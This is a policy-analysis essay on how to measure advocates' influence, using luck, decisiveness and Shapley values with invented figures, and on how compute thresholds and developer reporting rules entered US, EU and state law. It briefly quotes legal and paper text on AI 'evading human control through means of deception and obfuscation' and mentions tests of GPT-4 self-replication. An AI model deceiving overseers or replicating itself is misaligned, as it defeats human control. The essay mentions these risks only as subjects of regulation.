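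An AI safety advocate may want the government to know who is training the largest models, out of fear that people will lose control of such systems. Security officials may want the same information because they worry about rival states. If their ministry then asks for it, the advocate has been lucky in Barry's sense. But if the advocate briefed those officials five years earlier, or trained some of them before they joined the government, part of this year's luck is the result of earlier decisiveness, and someone who looked only at this year would miss it. Advocates can also be lucky when AI companies want the same rule they do. A large developer may support a reporting rule that it can easily afford and its smaller rivals cannot, and an advocate who wants that rule benefits from the developer's lobbying.

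*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) suggests telling power from mere benefit by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the actor had wanted something different. Someone who likes clean water and lives in a town with a good water system gets what they want, but if they came to prefer kombucha, the taps would still supply water. A mafia boss whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out may do just as little, but if he wanted something else, they would do that instead.

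Policy organisations sometimes change their minds, so researchers can occasionally use this test. Suppose an advocacy group decided that training compute was a poor measure and began to ask for test results on dangerous capabilities. If the ministry dropped FLOP from its form because the group had changed its position, this would be good evidence that the group had power over the form. If officials kept asking about FLOP because their security colleagues found it useful, the group had probably been lucky. The group's new arguments might have persuaded officials who had ignored its old ones, so a researcher would still need to know what the officials relied on the first time.

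Abizadeh extends the idea to a case that a division of credit cannot cover. He imagines a small business owner who cannot leave the country but gets low taxes because the government fears that hundreds of other small businesses will leave. He counts this owner as powerful because tax policy tracks what such owners want, though he grants that this owner's preferences cause nothing. This may fairly describe a privileged position, but an AI start-up that benefits from ministers' fear of losing its larger competitors has not put anything on the agenda or kept anything off it.

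### Two campaigns and one question

So far we have considered one advocate at a time, but in practice several groups usually press for the same thing. Barry's formula gives each group a separate answer, and these answers may be inconsistent. The invented numbers below give the chance that a government asks developers about training compute within a year.

| Who campaigns | Chance that the government asks |
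|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 |
| Group A only | 0.7 |
| Group B only | 0.6 |
| Both groups | 0.8 |

The joint effect of the two campaigns is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. There are at least three ways to say how much of it belongs to each group.

One way is to use the usual counterfactual measure, which asks what would have happened if one group had done nothing while the other carried on. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill recommending this measure for judging how much good a person has done. Without A the chance would have been 0.6, so A added 0.2. Without B it would have been 0.7, so B added 0.1. These figures are what each group contributes when added last. They are also the groups' decisiveness in Barry's sense, with each group's work counting as part of the other's luck.

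Another way is to credit each group with the effect it would have had alone. A would have raised the chance from 0.3 to 0.7, an effect of 0.4, and B from 0.3 to 0.6, an effect of 0.3.

The third way averages each group's contribution over the possible orders in which the groups could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had developed this method for dividing the gains of cooperation. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as their expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. With two groups, there are only two orders to average. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. B adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2.

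| Measure | Group A | Group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added last | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Added first | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Of these measures, only the Shapley values sum to the joint effect of 0.5, because the two campaigns partly duplicate each other. Alone they would add 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7, but together they add only 0.5, so their effects overlap by 0.2. Summing the "added first" figures counts this overlap twice, and summing the "added last" figures leaves it out. The Shapley values give half of it to each group. They average each group's effect over the two possible orders, and since the effects in either order take the total from 0.3 to 0.8, the averages also sum to 0.5.

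The counterfactual figures can also add up to more than the total. If A had the technical argument and B had access to ministers, they might achieve nothing separately and 0.5 together. Removing either would then eliminate the full 0.5, so each could truthfully tell its funders that it was responsible for all of it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a similar case in which two donors each take credit for 15 units of benefit from a project that produced 15 in all. The Shapley method credits each donor with 7.5.

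Other divisions would also sum to the correct total. One could divide credit by who acted first and, if A began before B, give A 0.4 and B 0.1. Shapley's method is the only one that meets four conditions at once: the shares sum to the total, players who contribute in exactly the same way get the same share, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two separate games can be added together. These conditions are sensible for partners dividing a profit. They have a drawback for a historian, who may care a great deal about who spoke to the minister first, because the calculation ignores the actual order of events.

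The answer also depends on how one counts the players. Suppose group A was two organisations that shared the work, and neither would have had any effect without the other. Averaging over the six possible orders of three players gives B about 0.23 and each half of A about 0.13. B's credit has risen and A's combined credit has fallen from 0.3 to 0.27, although nobody did anything different. Sempere found a much larger effect in a made-up example about vaccination. A charity's reminders get credit for 250,000 extra vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that all had to do their part.

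### The guess underneath

Nobody observed the 0.3, which stands for what the government would have done with neither campaign. It includes the influence of everything not in the table, such as officials' own reading, news stories, proposals from companies and the example of other countries. Suppose we change only this chance and keep the other three.

| Chance with no campaign | Joint effect | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
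|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A's credit at the top of the table is three times its credit at the bottom, and B's is seven times. A reasonable person could hold any of these views about a government that had begun on its own to worry about AI. A stays ahead of B by 0.1 throughout, so the ranking here is more robust than the amounts. But the ranking also relies on guesses about what each group would have achieved alone.

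If officials were already likely to ask, the chances with a single campaign would probably be higher as well. With chances of 0.6 for no campaign, 0.75 for A alone, 0.7 for B alone and 0.8 for both, A's value falls to 0.125 and B's to 0.075. The "added last" figures don't use the baseline, but A's figure still depends on the chance with B alone, which nobody observed either.

Once the government has asked, people usually want to know whether it would have asked without the campaigns. We can calculate this from the first set of numbers if we assume that the campaigns never discouraged an official from asking. The question had a 0.8 chance of appearing with the campaigns and a 0.3 chance without them, so the probability that it needed them is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or about 63 per cent. If the chance without them were 0.6, that probability would be 25 per cent. The published questionnaire is compatible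 with both figures.

Better evidence can narrow the range. Looking at similar governments that heard from neither group would give some idea of the baseline, and a draft that predates both campaigns would sharply raise the estimate. The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing which guess matters and by how much. A Shapley value is only as accurate as the guess that went into it, even if it is reported to two decimal places.

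### Whether, when and in what form

The invented chances covered a single year. If the government has a 0.3 chance of asking in any year without the campaigns, and a 0.8 chance with them, then over five years the chances are about 0.83 and 0.9997. The campaigns' joint effect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17 only because the deadline is later. The campaigns mostly saved time, cutting the average wait from about 3.3 years to 1.25. Many successful campaigns may also mostly save time, because a government that has good reasons to ask a question will often ask it eventually.

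Campaigners against lead paint have estimated such an effect. In late 2020 the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity, tested paint on sale in Malawi and gave the results to the country's Bureau of Standards, which then committed to begin implementing lead paint regulations. To estimate the benefit, LEEP (2021) compared regulation after one year with regulation after nine, so it claimed credit for eight years of earlier protection, not for the existence of the rule. LEEP called the nine years "a guess", since it did not know when someone else would have tested the paint and alerted the government. If the true figure had been five years, the campaign would have brought regulation forward by four years, and the estimated benefit would have been roughly half as large.

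Getting something done sooner can still be a big achievement. In *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries*, Rethink Priorities estimates that doubling the speed at which these countries introduce bans could spare 31 to 101 million children from exposure, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. LEEP also has an advantage over AI advocates because people know roughly what lead does to a child. The value of having a government ask about training compute two years sooner depends on what officials do with the answers, and on whether any model trained in those two years turns out to matter.

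A campaign may also change what a government asks without changing when it asks. Suppose a ministry has a 0.9 chance of questioning AI developers this year whatever anyone does. Without a campaign, it has a 0.2 chance of asking about training compute and would otherwise ask about revenue or numbers of users. A group with a good technical paper raises that chance to 0.7. The group has no effect on whether the ministry questions developers, but it raises the chance of a question about compute by 0.5.

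Effects on timing and form can grow. Lukes and Haglund cite the economist Brian Arthur's work on why technologies stay in use after better ones appear. Starting again is expensive, people have learned to use the old technology, others depend on it, and everyone expects it to continue. A ministry that has built its forms around FLOP, trained its staff to check the figures and agreed the unit with other governments has similar reasons to keep it. The group that suggested FLOP may then get its way for years without doing anything more, and an observer who saw only those years would call it lucky.

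### When either group would have been enough

Suppose the government would certainly have asked the question after hearing from either group, and certainly not without a campaign. Each group then scores one when added first, but zero when added last because the other would have succeeded anyway. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If removing either man would have changed nothing, the counterfactual measure gives neither any credit, which seems wrong, while the Shapley value gives them half each.

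Leaving out the officials also gives each group half the credit. A game in Shapley's paper shows what happens when they are included. Some players own a right glove and others a left glove. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. An official who can add a question to a form is in much the same position as the owner of the left glove if two groups have each sent in a usable proposal. Either proposal would be enough, so most of the credit goes to the official, and each group's share falls from a half to a sixth.

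Abizadeh uses an example to explain how someone can contribute to an outcome that didn't depend on them. Three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. Two pushes were needed and any two were enough, so no single push was necessary or sufficient. Each push was still a partial cause, because it was a necessary part of a sufficient pair. By the same test, if any two of three advocacy groups would have convinced a minister, and the minister listened to all three, all three helped to cause the decision.

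The case is different if one group persuades the official first. In another of Abizadeh's cases, one assassin gives a man a lethal dose of poison and a second shoots him dead before it works, so the poisoner did not cause the death. Likewise, if group A's memo arrives on Monday, the official writes the question on Tuesday, and group B's equally convincing memo arrives on Thursday, B did not cause the question to be asked. A Shapley calculation would still give them equal credit, because the chances of the question appearing with A alone, B alone and both are the same as before. Only evidence about dates and what the official had read can distinguish the two cases. B's memo does mean that the question would have appeared by the end of the week without A, so A only brought it forward by a few days.

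### Causal credit and praise

None of these measures accounts for effort, honesty, motive or whether the question was worth asking. A critic who thinks compute thresholds are a mistake can accept that group A's share was 0.3 and blame the group for it. Group A would get just as much causal credit if an arithmetic error in its paper had alarmed officials into acting. Group B's memo, which arrived on Thursday, had no effect, but the group may have done better, more careful work than A and deserve more praise.

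An actor can also help cause an outcome without exercising power. Abizadeh describes a man who takes out his wallet to give money to charity and is robbed as a result. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not want it. Similarly, an AI company could publicly denounce compute reporting and thereby introduce the idea to a minister who likes it. The company would have helped cause the question to be asked, but it would be odd to count this as a lobbying success.

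Hayward and Lukes distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves praise or blame, from political responsibility, which concerns outcomes that many people contributed to without any of them being at fault. Advocates who helped put training compute on a government's form may bear political responsibility. If developers later found ways to build dangerous models with much less compute, the advocates need not have done anything wrong by suggesting the measure, but it would be reasonable to expect them to help replace it.

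## Documents: how compute thresholds reached the law

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a campaign, but researchers can often use the dates on documents to establish who wrote something first. Compute thresholds suit this kind of research because an exact figure such as 10²⁶ operations is easy to trace from one text to the next. But the idea has three parts, which may have come from different people: the proposal that governments track compute, the proposal that legal duties begin above a certain amount, and the choice of that amount.

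### Before there was a threshold

People inside AI companies were measuring compute well before any law used it. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. They did not propose a rule. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should build the capacity to measure and monitor AI systems, though they focused more on what the systems could do than on the size of the training run.

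In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard made a much more specific proposal for how a government could verify that developers were obeying rules about large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would compare the two.

The US government also had experience regulating computation. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China based on how fast the chips calculate and exchange data. The officials who wrote those rules did not need an advocate to tell them that AI can be regulated through its hardware, though the rules concerned the speed of a chip and not the total computation used to train a model.

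### The paper of July 2023

The figure of 10²⁶ appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published less than four months before the first legal threshold. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It defined a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. That definition is hard to apply before training, when there is no model to test, but some of the proposed rules were meant to apply then.

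An appendix considers how a regulator might get around this. One "simple approach" would be to cover any foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10²⁶ FLOP. The appendix cites three advantages of such a rule: it is objective, a developer can apply it to a planned model, and anyone who can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. Because better algorithms would let developers get more from the same compute each year, the appendix also suggests lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

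Another option in the appendix was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. But a new model might use less compute than the safe one and still be riskier because of a better algorithm or dataset, and a regulator would struggle to tell which differences mattered. The appendix made no "definite recommendation". The 10²⁶ figure appears again as the threshold for an exemption, meant to reassure small and academic developers that the rules would not apply to them. According to a note, the compute alone for a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more.

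The paper proposed a threshold as one possibility and gave a number as an illustration, so saying that it recommended 10²⁶ would be an overstatement.

It is also hard to say whose paper it was. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that counts as an AI safety advocate when it presses for rules like these. But the paper credits the writing, research and convening to Anderljung and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. Of the 24 authors, eight listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm. Shavit, another author, contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. Whittlestone was also an author, and the acknowledgements thank Clark. The paper warns that neither its authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed everything in it.

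The acknowledgements list no funder, but they include thanks to Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had publicly disclosed its funding of GovAI. Neither this connection nor the OpenAI affiliations show that a funder or OpenAI chose the number.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters would be subject to new reporting duties, and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary issued a definition, the duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

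A separate clause covered clusters of machines in a single data centre that were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

The order cites no source for these numbers. But its definition of "dual-use foundation models" gives examples of dangerous capabilities that closely resemble those in the July paper.

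| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Lowering the barrier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities", with a note on "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
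| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Persuasion | Producing and spreading highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | No equivalent in the list |

The first three rows match so closely that coincidence is not a good explanation. Someone who helped write the order had probably read the paper, talked to someone who had, or worked from a text that both documents drew on. In the last row, disinformation is on the paper's list but not the order's. Somebody may have cut it, but the order doesn't record why or at whose request.

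Other parts of the order did not come from the paper's proposed definition. The appendix counts only floating-point operations, whereas the order also counts integer ones, so a developer can't avoid the rule by switching to integer arithmetic. The order also requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". Whoever proposed its 10²³ threshold for biology had a different idea of what the rules should cover from Anderljung and colleagues, who deliberately left out narrow models, including ones that optimise the virulence of pathogens, and suggested more targeted regulation for them.

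The paper had at least one personal connection to the White House through its co-author Tantum Collins. He had previously overseen work on AI and national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to his GovAI profile. Another co-author, the lawyer Kevin Wolf, had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. Former officials have contacts in government, but nothing public shows that either man passed on the number.

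### Why 10²⁶?

When officials announced the order, one told TIME that they had set the threshold so that it would not capture current models. CIO Dive quoted another, who understood that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and called the order forward-looking.

TIME also reported an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. GPT-4 was then the most capable publicly available model. An official who wanted the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute would have arrived at 10²⁶ without reading any paper's appendix. Epoch estimated that training compute was doubling every six months, and at that rate the largest runs would pass the threshold after about 14 months of growth.

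By the time officials drafted the order, companies, advocates and the White House had also been discussing versions of a rule that would exempt existing models. In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than those already released. That same month, Anderljung and colleagues reported that some of them would prefer to define frontier development by its aim of achieving new and broad capabilities, for example by looking for models trained with more compute than any already deployed.

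Some advocates wanted the threshold to cover current models. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy very large amounts of compute. It suggested starting at the level used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, about a fifth of the order's figure. If officials were following GovAI's circle on the number, they were therefore following only some of its members.

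According to the public record, several people in companies and universities had suggested monitoring compute, and the earliest of them had no threshold in mind. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a threshold as an option before the government adopted one, although they may not have been the first. Somebody in or near the White House chose 10²⁶ by the end of October 2023, probably to exempt existing models, but the record does not show who.

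### Europe on the other side of GPT-4

EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a lower power of ten than Biden's order used.

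The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, explains that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used twice that much compute. The two governments placed their thresholds on either side of GPT-4 because one wanted to exempt the frontier models of the time and the other wanted to include them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes 10²⁵ as at the frontier and 10²⁶ as above it.

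The Commission's answers cite Epoch only for the claim that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros. This shows that officials used Epoch's work on costs to explain the threshold after it was law, but it is very little evidence of who suggested 10²⁵ during the negotiations.

European law also relies less on compute than the American order did. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, based on its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. It can change the threshold or add new ones without new legislation.

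### California and New York

Other legislators soon copied the order's threshold in state bills. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which also set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. By that summer the bill covered only models that had also cost at least $100 million, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press article published by KSL. Wiener defended the threshold as a way to exclude models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", and said that the bill would not cover existing public models.

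Both figures appear in the July 2023 paper, but the match on $100 million adds little to the evidence that the bill's drafters used it. That was the cost of 10²⁶ operations at the time, so anyone who started from the order's number and asked a developer or an economist for the price would have reached a similar sum.

California's legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. The later Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, kept the threshold and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". New York's legislature had approved the RAISE Act that June with a similar threshold.

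| Instrument | Training compute | Other conditions or routes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if mainly on biological sequence data | Temporary figures until Commerce set its own |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ | Commission may designate other models |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ | Cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
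| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Cost above $100 million as first passed; amendments substituted revenue above $500 million |

The laws also differ over what to count. Developers usually improve a model after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples. The EU counts this extra computation towards the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 adds the computation used for fine-tuning and other later changes to the original total. These clauses are more distinctive than the main threshold, so a researcher tracing the origins of the state laws would probably learn more from them.

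### Companies, convenience and advocates

AI companies, as well as advocates, helped put the compute threshold in front of government. In May 2023, two months before the white paper, OpenAI's leaders wrote publicly that an international authority should oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability "or resources like compute". Two OpenAI employees then did much of the work on the paper. Calling the threshold a company proposal would still be misleading, since the paper's lead author worked for GovAI and other authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm.

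The companies also had reason to like a high threshold, because it would impose no immediate duties on the products they were selling. They may have shaped the number, but officials had their own reasons to avoid regulating products already in wide use.

Another possibility is that officials would have chosen compute whoever advised them, because little else is so easy to measure in advance. This is quite plausible. Revenue and number of users are unknown until a company releases its product, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable test of whether a model was dangerous.

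But compute was not the only measure available before training. Developers also choose the number of parameters in advance, and both governments used that number elsewhere. The American order sets a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, and a recital in the AI Act treats a billion as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A threshold based on parameters alone would have been worse, because a developer could stay under it by training a small model on far more data. The drafters had to understand this themselves or be told. Convenience explains why compute was one of the few options, and the published arguments for it may explain why governments preferred it to parameters.

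These explanations are compatible. It seems likely that officials wanted a measure they could apply early, found that specialists at companies and research organisations already agreed on one, and chose a level that exempted existing models. In that case the advocates made the choice easier and perhaps quicker, but officials had their own reasons to make it. In Barry's terms, the advocates would have had a good deal of luck as well as some decisiveness.

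### A filter and its critics

Governments use compute thresholds as a proxy for danger because compute is easier to measure. The choice of proxy determines which models officials examine, and therefore which problems they are likely to find.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the most careful case for compute thresholds. Both worked at GovAI, so they were defending an approach that a colleague had helped to propose. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the statistical pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, which makes failures more harmful.

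Each link in this chain is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the government's attention and require its developer to study the risks. Closer tests should then determine what safeguards the model needs. If those tests turn up nothing worrying, the developer should be able to drop any interim precautions.

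Heim and Koessler argue that, for this purpose, a rough measure available early is better than a precise one that arrives late. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can verify the total without seeing the developer's secrets. Training with less compute to avoid the rules is partly self-defeating, because it usually produces a weaker model. Costs rise with compute, so the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it.

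Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that thresholds as governments were using them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker saw no clear scientific support for treating compute as a measure of risk. The relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers can also improve a model with better data, better algorithms or more computation while it answers questions. Scaling laws also predict a model's average error much better than its particular abilities. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which favours thresholds, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² operations.

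Hooker was also one of the July 2023 paper's 24 authors. The paper listed many of the same problems, and its authors did not have to agree with one another, so her authorship conflicts with her criticism less than it may seem. Still, it is risky to assume that everyone named on a proposal supports a specific threshold.

Some arithmetic supports Hooker's worry about obsolescence. The same law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the compute would. That is a factor of 16 over three years. If the rate held, a model trained in October 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ three years earlier, when Biden signed his order, but would fall below even the EU's lower threshold. Improvements after training add to the problem. Heim and Koessler report that these can raise performance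 as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the actual total.

Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually and that regulators can update the threshold. They add that regulators may have reason to raise it as well as lower it, because officials may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, and because cheaper computing brings smaller companies within range. LawAI, an organisation that researches AI law, told California's working group on frontier models that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. That seems right, but the case for thresholds then depends on regulators making these updates, which they often postpone.

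The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both think compute measures risk poorly, and both would combine it with other measures. They differ most on how much error is acceptable in a filter. When the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork and later tests can correct the mistake. But a dangerous model that the threshold misses may never face those tests, because the filter is what triggers them. Heim and Koessler's defence works much better for the first kind of error than for the second. It is strongest in Europe, where the Commission has another way to bring in a model that the threshold misses.

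Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a related problem in the Associated Press article. Smaller models may do great harm because so many people use them, and a compute threshold will not bring that harm to anybody's attention. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users to the criteria, but that number is known only after release. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what they should, but thought some opponents were using this to argue for no regulation at all. Even if those opponents had selfish motives, the gap they pointed to may be real.

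### From compute to tested capability

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law and the EU still has its 10²⁵, but the federal government now uses a different measure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It instructs agencies to test models' cyber capabilities through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model" in a voluntary scheme.

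Such a test measures something closer to the danger, and it would catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. However, the government could not use it to learn about a training run that is still being planned. The test also would not catch a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. And because the process is classified, outsiders cannot work out which models it covers, although they could with the 10²⁶ threshold.

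### What matching words can prove

Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying when the wording is unusual, because a match is then less likely to occur without copying. Suppose that an official who had never seen the July 2023 paper, but wanted a round number above the training compute of every existing model, would have chosen 10²⁶ eight times out of ten, and that an official who was copying would always have chosen it. The match would then multiply the odds of copying by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of copying to about 56 per cent.

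The phrase about evading human control "through means of deception" and obfuscation is stronger evidence of copying. Suppose an independent drafter would use it one time in fifty, and a drafter with the paper at hand would keep it half the time. The match multiplies the odds of copying by 25, and the same person should now put the probability at about 96 per cent. These numbers are invented, but under most reasonable changes to them the odd phrase would still be stronger evidence than the round figure. The order probably borrowed some of its definition from the paper. Whoever borrowed it could easily have seen 10²⁶ in the appendix, but may not have taken the figure from there.

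A shared figure can also be a coincidence. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations to help identify general-purpose models, while Biden's order used the same number for models trained mainly on biological data. The two clauses have nothing else in common, and thresholds set at powers of ten can easily match by chance because there are few to choose from.

The order may have taken some of its wording from an earlier report on foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and others, rather than from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The order describes a model "trained on broad data" that generally uses self-supervision, a method in which a model learns from unlabelled text. This is close to a definition that Anderljung and colleagues quote from the Bommasani report.

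CIO Dive and the Associated Press both mistakenly described 10²⁶ as a number of operations per second, which is a speed, instead of a total number of operations. Editors of old manuscripts often use shared mistakes to trace copying, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same error independently. But the abbreviations for these two measures are almost identical, so journalists could easily have made this mistake without copying anyone.

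Later accounts of who deserves credit need checking against publication dates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as having emerged as a standard. For the general approach of linking scrutiny to compute, it cites Anderljung and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others, and Heim and Koessler. Heim and Koessler published after Biden's order, so they cannot have inspired it. Anderljung and colleagues quote a definition of frontier AI from Shevlane's paper, but that definition concerns capabilities and design, not an amount of compute. Citations like these are much better evidence of which works scholars now find useful than of what officials read in 2023.

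Private persuasion leaves no wording to compare. A company's lobbyist may have talked an official out of a lower threshold, or an advocate may have persuaded one by telephone to keep the whole clause, and the published order would look the same. The disinformation clause may be missing because of such a conversation, or because a lawyer thought it would raise free speech problems.

Some of this may come out after January 2030, when American law first lets the public request records from Biden's White House, although a former president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. An early draft with a different number in it, or an email attaching the July paper, would be strong evidence about who supplied the figure, but it would not show what the drafters would have written if the paper had never appeared.

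## Documents: how governments came to ask developers for reports

A compute threshold determines only which developers must report. The contents of their reports probably affect the agenda more, because officials find it hard to take up a problem that nobody tells them about. Many of these reporting rules also went through published drafts, so readers can see what changed. The changes are easy to follow for incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and how much risk a developer will accept.

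### A list that companies had already signed

In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, covering its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and whatever safety test results they could responsibly disclose. They also promised to share information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Outsiders who found weaknesses could win prizes, but the text offered no protection to employees who reported them. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial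 Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined.

The White House published no drafts, so we can't tell which items the companies proposed. But four testing subjects from the July commitments reappeared, in the same order, in Executive Order 14110 in October. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, developers had to report any test results on those subjects, according to the text in the Federal Register.

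| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Models that copy themselves | Self-replication or propagation |
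| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not in the list |

The drafters almost certainly reused the earlier list, so the question is who shaped that list in July. Self-replication has a visible earlier source. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit concerned about losing control of AI, had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own. Within eight months, the government required reports on a subject that one nonprofit had tested on one company's model. By then the companies had less reason to resist, since one of them had already published such a result.

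### Asking under a defence law

Bias may have disappeared from the list because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department reasoned that because arms manufacturers were building AI into their products, the government needed to know who was developing large models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether an enemy could misuse them.

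A question about biased hiring software would be hard to justify on those grounds, and the order dealt with discrimination elsewhere. The question could have been left out without anyone suppressing it. But by using a defence law, the White House had committed itself to asking mostly about defence. Some critics thought even this went too far. Chilson (2024), testifying before a House oversight panel, accepted that many of the order's information-gathering instructions were lawful but called the new reporting obligations on private companies a misuse of the Act.

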